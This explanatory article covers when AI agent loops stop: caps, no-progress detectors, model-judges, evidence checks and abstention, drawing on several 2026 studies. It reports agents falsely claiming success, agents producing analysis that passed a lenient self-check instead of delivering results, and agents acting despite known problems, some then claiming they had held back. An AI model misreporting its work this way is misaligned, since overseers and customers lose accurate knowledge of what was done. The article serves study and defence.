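The first signal is the most common, probably because it needs no extra instructions, as every turn either contains a tool call or doesn't. But this also means any message without a tool call can end the run. If the support agent writes "I'll update the modem's software now" but doesn't call the tool, the run ends without the update. In a test by Wang and colleagues, 45.5% of runs under this rule stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted, which passed control to a user who had nothing to add.

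Markers can fail because the model omits them. In the same test, 22.7% of the runs that required a marker ended because it was missing. The version with markers also had a task completion rate 13 percentage points lower than the version that stopped on a turn without tool calls. Only the marker version had reporting instructions in its prompt, so the instructions may have caused part of the difference.

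A runtime can also record the wrong reason for a run ending. OpenHands, a runtime for coding agents, sets a run's status to "finished" when the model replies with text and no tool call. A different detector assigns the "stuck" status. If the model stops calling tools halfway through a task, OpenHands therefore logs the run as finished, and a developer who counts statuses will overestimate how often the agent succeeds.

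A finishing tool makes stopping an explicit action and lets the model give a reason. A stopping rule in the runtime can avoid relying on the model's judgment, but developers have to write one for each kind of task.

### Further exits

Developers combine the stop signal with up to five other exits. If the runtime itself checks whether the goal is met, for example with a speed test, and stops when the check passes, the ending is a completion. If the run stops because it reaches an iteration cap or uses up its budget, the ending is a limit stop.

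A no-progress detector stops the loop when recent turns have brought no improvement. Such a stop is normally abandonment, or a hand-over if the runtime then passes the ticket to a technician.

A fatal error, such as the model supplier closing the provider's account, is an interruption because the agent would otherwise have continued. Most errors aren't fatal. If a modem rejects a command, the runtime can return the error message to the model, which can then try something else.

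This loop for the support agent has all of these exits and uses invented limits. The agent's finishing tool, `finish`, takes a reason.

```
calls = 0; spent = 0; stale = 0
best = speed_test()

repeat:
    if someone has cancelled:         stop "cancelled"      # interruption
    if calls = 20:                    stop "call limit"     # limit stop
    if spent >= 2 dollars:            stop "budget"         # limit stop

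    reply = call_model(history)
    if the call fails for good:       stop "fatal error"    # interruption
    calls = calls + 1
    spent = spent + price of the call

    if reply is only text:            stop "asked customer" # hand-over
    if reply is finish("hopeless"):   stop "gave up"        # abandonment
    if reply is finish("done"):
        result = speed_test()
        if result >= 50:              stop "goal verified"  # completion
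    else:
        result = run_tools(reply)
    add reply and result to history

    if result contains a speed above best:
        best = that speed; stale = 0
    else:
        stale = stale + 1
    if stale = 6:                     stop "no progress"    # abandonment
```

The loop checks the caps before each model call, so the model's output can't bypass them, though the last call can still push spending slightly over the budget. The loop checks the goal after the model signals that it is done. If that check fails, the loop adds the low reading to the history and the agent keeps working.

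If the twentieth call installs the update that fixes the connection, the loop stops at the call limit even though the speed is now 53 Mbit/s. Running one last speed test after the loop reaches the limit would let the runtime file the ticket correctly.

The limit of six turns without an increase in the measured speed is also a compromise. Reading the modem's error log doesn't raise the speed, so a limit of two turns could end a careful diagnosis just before the agent found the fault.

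### Stop conditions in published loops

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) studies fifty loops from the Loop Library, a public catalogue. Each loop is a written specification that a person gives to a coding agent instead of step-by-step prompts. In Macedo's scheme, a specification should name the states in which the loop can end: success, no-op, blocked, stalled or exhausted.

Success and no-op, which means there was nothing to do, both count as completion. A stalled loop ends in abandonment, and an exhausted loop ends in a limit stop. A blocked loop could end in abandonment or a hand-over. The scheme has no separate state for interruption, but Macedo insists that an error or an exhausted budget must never count as success.

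One of Macedo's examples is a loop that writes tests for a program. It succeeds when a command reports that the tests cover all the code in a chosen folder. It stops for lack of progress after two rounds without improvement, and it ends as exhausted when it reaches a maximum number of turns.

Of the fifty loops, 74% have named end states and 66% have a goal that a fixed check can verify. Half rely mainly on a deterministic check, such as whether a command exits without an error. Another fifth rely mainly on a rule, such as a required file format, and 22% on another model's judgement.

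Ordinary practice is probably worse than these figures suggest. Macedo coded the loops alone, from one catalogue, and people who publish their loops may take more care over them than others do. Writing down a stop condition also doesn't enforce it. If the specification mentions a maximum of ten turns but the runtime doesn't count them, the limit depends on the agent to keep count and stop.

### Loops without a reliable limit

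*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 6,549 public repositories of Python agent applications for missing limits in the code. It used IAL-Scan, a program that analyses code without running it.

IAL-Scan first translates code for eight frameworks into a common form that records loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data and limits. This step is necessary because many agent loops don't look like loops in the source code. In LangGraph, for example, a developer may connect step A to step B and step B back to step A, and the framework repeats them. IAL-Scan then draws a graph of which steps can lead to which, finds the cycles, and selects those that call a model or tool or keep adding to stored data. Finally, it checks whether a limit covers each selected cycle.

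Turn caps, retry caps, timeouts, budgets and framework default caps all counted as limits if they covered the repeated path. An exit that depended on the model's output did not count, and a cap on an inner agent did not count if an outer loop could keep restarting that agent. By this standard, the stop signals that thirteen of the seventeen frameworks rely on are not limits, and each needs a cap as well.

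The program found 340 candidate loops. A language model filtered these down to 74, and two of the researchers read the code and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common faults were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited rounds of tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14).

In one case, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA handled an empty reply from the model by adding the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again, with no limit on retries. If the model had kept returning empty replies, the program would have kept running, and each call would have cost more than the last because the conversation kept growing.

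The true number of such loops is higher than 68. When Hou and colleagues checked alerts from two other methods, they found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. The filter was also unstable, keeping only 64 of the same 68 cases on one repeat run and 60 on another.

Still, the 47 projects are only 0.7% of those searched, and a loop without a limit doesn't necessarily run forever. Presumably it usually ends when the model stops calling tools or returns a usable reply. The researchers didn't measure how often these loops fail to stop in practice.

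### What a cap guarantees

A cap guarantees that the loop ends and, if each step has a maximum price, limits what it can cost. If a model call costs at most ten cents, 20 calls cost at most two dollars. Caps multiply in nested loops. An outer loop of ten rounds that starts a 20-call agent each round can make 200 calls, so Macedo recommends a cap that allows for nesting. A cap does not reliably limit harm, because a single call can erase a modem's settings.

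Reaching a cap also doesn't show whether the work is finished. If nothing else stops it, the agent will reach call 20 whether the line is repaired or still dead. Wang and colleagues recorded default caps of 5 iterations in Semantic Kernel, 10 in Home Assistant, 20 steps in the Vercel AI SDK and 500 iterations in OpenHands, which suggests that caps are only loosely related to the task. These frameworks serve different purposes and don't all count the same thing, but none of the defaults can reflect how hard a particular ticket is.

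LiveKit Agents, a framework for voice agents, forbids further tool calls once the agent reaches its limit, so that the model has to respond instead of falling silent. That is better for the caller, but the closing message may sound as if the agent finished the task, so the runtime should record separately that a limit ended the run.

A cap can reasonably serve as the main stopping rule when tasks are similar and early results reveal little about how much work remains. A fixed number of rounds may then do about as well as any test. Ferguson's proofreader could choose the number of readings in advance for this reason. But how well the cap works depends on how well the designer knows earlier tasks, and the agent will still stop too soon on an unusually hard ticket.

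### Detecting that nothing is changing

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared fixed caps with a no-progress detector. One language model answered a question from supplied passages, a second criticised the answer, and the first revised it, for up to six rounds.

The detector's first signal is how much the answer's meaning has changed. A small model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The change between two drafts is

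*d*ₜ = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁)

where *e*ₜ is the embedding of draft *t* and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, *d*ₜ is 0.

The second signal is a quality score between 0 and 1 that another model assigns using the passages and the correct answer. An agent in real use wouldn't have the correct answer, so this version of the detector had an unrealistic advantage.

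After each round from the second onwards, the program makes four checks in this order:

1. The critic has approved the draft.
2. The last two changes were both below 0.06.
3. The quality score has not risen since the previous round.
4. The loop has reached the maximum number of rounds.

Any one of these ends the loop. Shrivastava's text describes the loop as halting only when the answer has stopped both changing and improving, but the published code halts when either condition is met.

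One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The changes between drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the second check stopped the loop after round four. By then the answer had grown from 16 words to 162, mostly without changing its meaning.

The table gives the results for 60 test questions, compared with always running six rounds.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Quality score |
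|---|---|---|---|
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Change in meaning, with a six-round cap | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All four checks | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best round, chosen with hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The detector based on meaning saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a cap of three rounds saved more, and returning the first draft saved the most. The full set of checks stopped earlier than the simple detector but used more than twice as many tokens as the six-round loop, because it called the quality judge after every round. The critic's approval never ended a run early when it was tested as the only signal.

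This is weak evidence for no-progress detection, but the test was unfavourable. The questions had short answers that the model could often give in its first draft, so there was little to gain from revising. Shrivastava suggests testing on longer writing tasks next.

The last row of the table shows that, for many questions, one draft was clearly better than any that the practical rules returned. An agent that could identify and keep its best draft could therefore run too long without losing quality.

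The detector also does not show whether a lack of change means success or failure. In Shrivastava's loop, a stable answer counts as finished, but on the customer's old copper line, a stable speed of 35 Mbit/s means the repair has failed. The runtime therefore needs a separate test of the goal to determine whether the task is complete or should be abandoned.

### Stagnation that looks like progress

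An agent can also keep producing new work that achieves nothing. A detector that compares drafts won't catch this, because the drafts keep changing.

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated how many sign-ups each version would get. After each cycle, a gate either accepted the agent's change or restored the previous version. They compared three gates, with three runs of six cycles for each.

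The first gate relied on the agent's own claim that the change was an improvement. The agent claimed this in all 54 cycles, so the gate accepted every change, even though sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of the cycles. On average, sign-ups rose from 33.3 to a peak of 95.0, then fell to 76.7 by the end. In one run, the agent removed unnecessary steps and rewrote the landing page, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three cycles. It then added testimonials and other plausible extras, and sign-ups fell to 91.

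The second gate used a stronger model, which read the complete files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was more critical, but 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. The final average was 86.7.

The third gate used the simulator's count and accepted a change only if sign-ups rose. It reached 113.0. This rule prevented it from accepting harmful changes, so how often the stronger model accepted them is more informative.

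That model could judge work when it had the evidence. In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as having an email field and exactly three steps, and the model accepted no useless changes. In the first task, it lacked a measurement of how the changes affected sign-ups.

Every run lasted six cycles, so this experiment tested which changes a loop accepts, not when it stops. But a no-progress detector also depends on whether each change is an improvement, and one that relied on this agent's claims would never have fired. The sizes of these differences may not carry over to other tasks, because there were three runs per gate and the simulator penalises long pages.

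An outside measurement can also be too narrow. When the agent removed email confirmation, simulated sign-ups rose and the third gate counted this as progress. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, and a real business might well prefer that decision.

Park and Choi began this work after seeing a similar failure in a real web service, where an agent loop ran for 61 cycles over six weeks. The loop's own check accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. The agent produced an analysis of this stagnation, which also passed because the check rewarded new analysis. After an outside check began to require real results, the agent moved from analysis to releasing changes in its next cycles. This was a single deployment with no comparison group.

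The support agent's runtime should therefore use the speeds it measures to count turns without progress. On the old copper line, the speed will stay near 35 Mbit/s, so the loop will stop after six turns, no matter how many new explanations the agent writes.

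## Whether agents can tell that they have finished

Most agent frameworks end the loop on a signal from the model, so they depend on the model to recognise that its task is done. In 2026, several researchers tested whether models can do this by comparing agents' reports with the actual state of their environments.

Wang and colleagues recorded a run much like the invented support ticket example. An agent had to raise the speed of a simulated connection to at least 200 megabits per second, the test's threshold for "excellent". The measured speed was 27.5, but the model called its `done()` tool and the runtime stopped.

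### Defining the two errors

| | The agent reports success and stops | The agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| The goal holds | Correct completion | Overrun |
| The goal doesn't hold | False completion | Correct while success is still possible, overrun once it isn't |

The table leaves out giving up too early, where the stop is premature but the report is true.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, wrote formal tests for ten types of agent failure. They drew partly on MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. In simplified notation, a run shows premature termination if

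¬goalMet(*o*, *E*)

where *o* is the agent's final output and *E* is the set of end conditions in its instructions. It shows a "termination miss", their name for overrun, if

|*P*| > 0 ∧ continued(*f*, *P*)

where *f* is a step that gives the final answer and *P* is the set of the agent's steps after it. A language model evaluates goalMet and continued.

Both formulas check the agent's output, not the environment, so they miss some of the errors in the table. If the support agent gets the connection to 53 Mbit/s and then keeps changing settings without writing to the customer, it has given no final answer, so the second formula detects nothing. If the agent sends a complete and well-formatted closing message about a connection still at 31 Mbit/s, goalMet may well accept it. Another of the ten tests checks for groups of steps that repeat without progress, which would catch some overrun on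 hopeless tasks.

Wang and colleagues count a false completion each time they check a run and the model reports "completed" but the true state, judged from the environment, is anything else. They divide the count either by all the checks or only by those where the model made a report. If a model seldom reports, a few false claims can be a small share of the checks but a large share of its reports.

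Overrun, when an agent continues after the task is done, has had less attention. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 types of exception in agent workflows. One is "Stopping Too Early", but none is named for overrun.

### How often agents claim success falsely

Bi and colleagues built their dataset by inserting roughly equal numbers of each type of fault into successful runs, so it can't show how common each error is in practice. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) instead examined 9,876 runs by eight families of models from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. In this benchmark, an agent with tools serves a simulated customer, and a program checks whether the environment ends up in the right state.

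Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching the agents' closing messages for set phrases. A phrase such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an honest failure. By this method, 36% of the failures were false successes, 44% were honest and the rest were unclear. A manual check of 200 runs agreed with the labels in 91.5% of cases.

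False success made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. Across all runs, it occurred in about one in ten for airline and retail and one in 270 for telecom.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, while in the other two domains only the agent can change anything. A customer who can see that the phone still has no signal is likely to say so before the agent closes the case. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain of its kind and had just 15 false successes. The run that stopped at 27.5 also came from the telecom tasks, but in a mode with no simulated customer. In that mode, runs that ended on the model's own `done()` signal scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks for GPT-4.1 and on 30 of 114 for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues note that a zero score doesn't by itself prove a false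 claim.

The rates also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts. In the runs Advani inspected, the reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked but no check of whether it had.

In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and music, false success made up 75.8% of the failures Advani counted. This figure covers older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and only failed runs in which the agent wrote an explicit verdict of success or failure to a database. It leaves out 3,120 runs that ended with no verdict. An advantage of this method is that the labels don't depend on how anyone interprets the wording of a message.

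### Progress reports during a task

A closing message shows only what an agent believes at the end. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether models can report their progress throughout a task, so they added one instruction to τ²-bench. Every message to the customer had to end with one of four tags:

- NEEDS_INFO, while the agent is still gathering information
- READY, when it is about to act but has changed nothing
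- POST_OBS, when it has changed something but the task isn't done
- COMPLETED, when nothing remains to be done

Before looking at the model's tag, a program determined the correct one by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the resulting state. The environment's state is the same whether the agent is gathering information or about to act, so either tag counted as correct at that point.

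Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Seven almost always supplied the tag and four almost never did. The table gives the percentage of correct tags for five of the seven.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (wrapper removed) | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (wrapper removed) | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |
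| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 |

GPT-6 Astra put all of its replies inside JSON, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so with about a third. The program that read the tags rejected these replies, so Astra scored 0% at every stage under the strict rules. Wang and colleagues then removed the JSON wrapper to read the tags inside. The higher figures therefore measure the content of the tags, including tags that a runtime looking in the expected place would have missed.

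Most of the errors behind GPT-4.1's low score of 5.8% wouldn't stop a loop. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the well-formed wrong tags named a stage the agent had already left, such as READY. A runtime that uses the tag only to decide whether to continue would correctly continue on READY. The other 10–18% were COMPLETED. At that rate, GPT-4.1 would falsely signal completion in somewhere between 9% and 17% of mid-task messages. That is still a lot for a signal that ends the run, since an agent may send several such messages in one task.

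The newest models make the opposite error. When GPT-6 Astra mislabelled the stage of a finished task, it always reported an earlier one, so a runtime that relied on the tag would have kept it working. Much of this seems to come from waiting for the customer. Astra never reported COMPLETED at the 42 checkpoints where the customer hadn't yet said anything like "it works now", or at the 18 where it had correctly handed the problem to a person. It was right at 65 of the other 75. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for a support agent, but it doesn't match the instructions' definition of COMPLETED. Wang and colleagues identified confirmations by keywords and don't claim that caution caused the errors.

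Tagging correctly is also different from completing the task. In one run, GPT-5.5 solved the customer's problem even though both of its mid-task tags were wrong.

### The same reports in scripted tasks

In a natural conversation, researchers can't choose when a report falls due. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a testbed of 12 invented scenarios in scheduling and customer support. In one, the user wants to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The conversation history is fixed, and the model writes only the next reply. Each scenario has four points where a report is due and one where the model should call a tool without reporting. A program determines the correct answer from the task's state before the model replies.

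For instance, after the meeting has moved, the model should report that work remains. It can fail by notifying the participants straight away instead of reporting, omitting the tag, formatting the tag incorrectly, or naming the wrong stage.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison gave significantly more accurate reports once the task was finished, by 29 to 89 percentage points. One Qwen model was correct 97.9% of the time at the end but 2.9% of the time after the first step. When models made errors here, they mostly left out the tag or called a tool when they should have reported. They gave the wrong stage much less often than in τ²-bench.

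The weakness at completion also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 5 was correct after completion 63.6% of the time in τ²-bench, on the 106 tasks Wang and colleagues counted, but 98.8% of the time in StageIF. A scripted history may make it more obvious that nothing is left to do.

Telling the models the true stage hardly helped, so not knowing it can't be the main reason for the missing reports. A reminder at the end of the prompt improved results by at most 9.3 points. Reasoning changed the type of errors more than the number of errors on the four models where Wang and colleagues could switch it on and confirm that it was working.

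In another test, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool the model needed for the remaining step and, at the same time, assigned that step to another system. The step was still undone, so the model should still have reported the task as unfinished. Across nine models, the rate of false completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%.

The models were plausibly reporting on their own share of the work. An agent that can't do the last step and isn't responsible for it has nothing left to do, but it should end by handing the task over. If the support agent sends a cable fault to a field engineer and signals "completed", the runtime may close the ticket before anyone has repaired the cable. The test changed two things together, so the main result can't show how much each contributed to the rise.

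Wang and colleagues don't rank the models, because each name stands for a model together with the way its supplier served it. Some ran with reasoning switched off, which others don't allow. They also don't claim that the stage of a task causes the errors, since the conversation gets longer and the available actions change as the stage advances. The tests don't show what a model represents internally, or that wrong mid-task tags made tasks fail. In the trial where a marker in the text controlled the loop, many markers were missing, but only 1.6% of the runs ended in premature completion.

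### Reaching the goal and carrying on

Language-model agents that control a simulated robot often fail to detect that they have finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 household tasks, such as turning on a lamp. Each model received only the view in front of the robot and no message about whether an action had worked. It had to end each task with a report, such as "success" or "fail".

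Each run has two scores. *W* is 1 if the goal holds when the run ends. *B* is 1 if the goal holds and the agent also ended the run with a correct report. The difference between the averages, *W* − *B*, is the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal but didn't correctly report it.

| Model | *W* (%) | *B* (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 1.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 3.3 |
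| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 4.1 |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but Doubao scored 19.7 points higher on *B*. InternVL met the goal in 399 runs, but in 201 of them it used up its steps without making a report, mostly by continuing to move around the house. A benchmark that required the agent to stop by itself would have counted these 201 runs as ordinary failures.

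*W* depends only on the final state, so an agent that turns the lamp on, keeps going and turns it off again counts as never having succeeded. The difference between the scores therefore leaves out this kind of overrun, which is the most harmful.

A small difference doesn't mean that an agent stops reliably, either. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, made a false report in 69.9% of its runs. It rarely reached the goal, so it had few chances to fail to report success. Chen and colleagues therefore look at false reports and missing reports separately.

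Across the ten models analysed most closely, 65–88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it hadn't moved closer to the object or changed anything relevant. The model may have misjudged what it saw, or it may report success to end the task when it can't find another action to try. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Better vision would help with the first, while the second calls for an acceptable way for the agent to give up.

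When agents reported correctly, they did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after first reaching the goal. Overrun in this test was therefore mostly a complete failure to stop rather than a short delay.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether agents failed to report only because they kept getting stuck. They added one signal for an object out of reach and another for a blocked path, neither of which showed whether the task was done. With these signals, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 13.9 points more often, and its correct reports rose by nearly as much. Claude Sonnet 4 became less quick to claim success but hardly any better at recognising it. Its false reports fell by 23 points, but it ran out of steps without a report 8.5 points more often, and *B* rose by only 0.9.

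All of this took place in simulated houses. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that requiring a report may create errors that a plain stop button would not.

### Asking another model to check

Developers often have a second language model read the record of a run and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on τ²-bench, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any of the prompts tested, even when given the full task specification.

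The judges tended to rate runs with confident phrases such as "successfully updated" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever had happened. The best result, 0.64, came from removing the agent's closing message before the judge read the record.

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the words and short phrases that appear in a run. They scored about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in their training data. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that such a classifier rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

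That is useful for choosing which closed tickets to review, but too unreliable for deciding whether an agent may stop. A classifier trained on airline tasks did much worse on retail tasks, and vice versa, with an AUROC of at most 0.70. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, 20–25% of both the classifiers' and the judges' verdicts changed. Newer judges might do better than these five, but any judge that sees only the record has to infer the state of the environment from what the agent wrote and what the tools returned. Advani recommends checking that state directly where mistakes have serious consequences.

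### Evidence-carrying termination

Liu proposes that an agent should have to prove its claim before the runtime lets it stop. The method, evidence-carrying termination, uses three records:

- The *contract* lists what the final answer must contain, which calculations are allowed and what evidence each item needs. Someone other than the agent writes it before the run.
- The *evidence ledger* holds a receipt for each tool call, with its result, whether it succeeded, and which customer or date it concerns. A piece of software called the adapter creates the receipts.
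- The *certificate* is the agent's claim. For each required item, it gives a value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that connects them.

When the agent wants to stop, a program without a language model makes these checks:

1. The certificate refers to this task and this ledger. It contains a digest of each, a short code that would no longer match if the record had changed.
2. Every required item is there, with no forbidden extras.
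3. Every receipt it cites exists and comes from a call that succeeded.
4. The receipts concern the right subject and period, and there are as many as the contract requires.
5. The contract allows the calculation.
6. *Replay*: the program repeats the calculation from the receipts and gets the value the agent claimed, within a set tolerance.

If every check passes, the run ends as complete. If any check fails, the agent has to continue and receives a code for the reason. The agent also has to continue if the checking program has an error.

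Suppose the support agent's contract requires the average of three speed tests on the customer's line, taken after the last change to the modem. The tests show 52, 54 and 53 Mbit/s. The agent claims 53 and cites all three, so the certificate passes. The certificate would fail the fourth check if one of the tests came from a neighbour's line, and it would fail the replay if the agent claimed 58.

Liu's contracts establish that a reported value is correct, but not that it is high enough. Three readings of 31 would also support a certificate for 31, so the provider would have to add a rule that the average must be at least 50. The method also can't determine that a task is hopeless, so the runtime needs a separate rule for giving up.

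Liu compared several stopping rules on invented data tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. Half of the runs began with the work finished and half with something missing that the agent could still find. The controller in the table reproduces an existing design. It uses a fairly permissive critic to approve completion and allows one recovery attempt if the agent is stuck. The full-trace critic is a language model that reads the whole record.

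| Stopping rule | Premature stops on unfinished work (of 66) | Refusals to stop on finished work (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Full-trace critic | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

The full-trace critic rejected nearly a third of the finished work and took the most turns. On average, the evidence check used 0.9 more turns and 4,653 more tokens per run than the controller, at an estimated extra cost of about a quarter of a cent. That would be a small cost for most support tickets, given how many false completions the check avoided.

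The evidence check made agents finish only slightly more often than the controller did. In 35 of the 132 runs, the agent didn't reach a supported completion within its budget of four decisions and three extra tool calls. Since the method never rejected finished work, these were presumably runs that began with something missing. The check stops an agent from making an unsupported claim, but the agent still has to find the missing evidence.

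The perfect scores come from conditions that suit the method. In an earlier test on fixed records, it accepted none of 288 faulty claims, while the critic at the centre of the controller accepted 252. But Liu had designed those faults to break requirements that the program checks. When Liu switched off the replay, the program accepted all 36 claims with an altered value. The later test added three new types of fault, and the method made no premature stops in 18 runs with them. All the tasks were synthetic, one model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) did the planning, and the main result rests on 22 tasks with repeated runs.

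The provider also has to trust the contract and the adapter. If the contract covers only download speed, the agent can stop with a valid certificate while the customer's uploads still fail. If the speed test measures the link between the modem and the exchange instead of the whole connection, the adapter will record a misleading 53, and the replay will confirm it. Liu states that a certificate shows only that the recorded evidence supports the claim.

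Someone also has to write a contract for each kind of task. This is easiest for tasks like the speed repair, where a single measurement after the last change would catch most false completions even without a certificate. The certificate is more useful when an answer combines many observations, such as a report on every fault in the district last month, because a person would find it hard to notice one missing or misattributed record. The method has nothing to check when there is no agreed list of what a finished answer must contain, which is the case for many tasks.

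## Stopping before the goal is reached

A completion check can keep an agent from claiming success too early, but it doesn't help when the task is impossible, unclear or dangerous. The agent then has to stop without success and leave things in order. In recent tests, language models often detected a problem with a task but continued anyway.

### Four ways to stop short

An agent that shouldn't finish a task can decline to start it, ask for information, give up midway or hand the task over. Declining and giving up are both forms of abandonment, and asking is a temporary hand-over.

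| Choice | What the agent must know | Cost of choosing it wrongly | Cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to start | The request and the available tools already show that the task is impossible or unacceptable | A feasible task stays undone | Wasted work, or harm from the first action |
| Ask for information | Which missing fact would change the next action, and who has it | A delay and some of that person's time | The agent acts on a guess |
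| Give up midway | More attempts aren't worth their cost, and earlier actions have left certain things unfinished | The work so far is lost | Overrun |
| Hand over | Somebody else can do the task, is available and will accept it | An expert spends time on a routine job | The agent keeps trying something it can't do |

Declining a task at the start leaves nothing to undo, but the agent has to decide when it knows least about the task. If the provider's records show the limit of the old copper line, the support agent can decline the repair at once. If the records don't mention the line, the agent has to attempt the repair, and it will have changed the modem's settings by the time it gives up.

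Asking a question or running a diagnostic test is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does. If a customer has two modems and doesn't say which is slow, asking takes a minute and may keep the agent from restarting the wrong one. But if the agent can test both modems in less time, it should do that instead.

A hand-over isn't complete until somebody accepts the task. If the agent stops after sending a ticket to an engineer who is on holiday, nobody is repairing the line.

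### Testing agents on pairs of tasks

A test with only impossible tasks would give a perfect score to an agent that refused everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the environment. The agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask a question in the other. It scores only if it gets both right, so always acting or always refusing earns zero, and choosing at random earns at most 25%.

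The pairs cover eight scenarios. The examples below are invented, and the scores are averages over the 17 models tested.

| Scenario | Example for the support agent | Both tasks right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | The customer wants a new password but doesn't say what it should be | 51 |
| Ambiguous action | "Reset the modem" could mean restarting it or erasing its settings | 39 |
| Conflicting constraints | She wants an update tonight and no interruption, but the update needs a restart | 33 |
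| High stakes | The request would erase the settings of every modem in the district | 36 |
| Insufficient tools | The fault is in the street cabinet, which the agent can't control | 67 |
| Tool failure | The speed test returns an error every time | 56 |
| Conflicting evidence | Two records give different contract speeds | 28 |
| Emergent risk | Midway, the agent learns that a medical alarm uses the connection | 55 |

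The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and the average across models was 45.7%. Models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those where they should have held back.

The models did best when a tool was missing or broken, probably because the agent can't easily continue without it. When two records conflict, an agent can pick one and carry on. In the three scenarios where the warning sign appears only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's output, so lack of information wasn't the main problem. The models held back no more reliably when the task would change something than when it only asked for a report.

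Liu and colleagues sorted the runs in which an agent should have held back. In 59.9% of them, the agent held back and told the user so. In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting. In 17.8%, it took no critical action but never clearly refused or asked a question, so the user couldn't tell what was wrong. In the remaining 2.6%, it went ahead and then claimed to have held back.

The last group is the smallest and the most dangerous. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. An agent can avoid this error by checking everything it can before the first step it can't undo. The support agent, for instance, should confirm that the new software works with the modem before deleting the old version.

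Models with similar overall scores can suit different jobs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, practically the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those it shouldn't have, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. If these rates applied to 1,000 support requests, 50 of which the agent shouldn't carry out, Opus would make about 7 fewer wrongful attempts than Gemini but fail on 133 more ordinary requests. Opus would be the better choice only if a wrongful attempt did at least about 20 times as much harm as a failed request.

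Each model ran each task once, another language model judged the final replies, and newer models have come out since. The scores also don't show whether agents choose well between refusing and asking, because both count as correct. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian that separates these responses. It places a checkpoint before each tool call. If the request is incomplete, the evidence unverified or the agent unauthorised, the checkpoint blocks the call, and the agent asks a question, runs a limited check or hands the task over.

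### Recognising a blocker and acting on it

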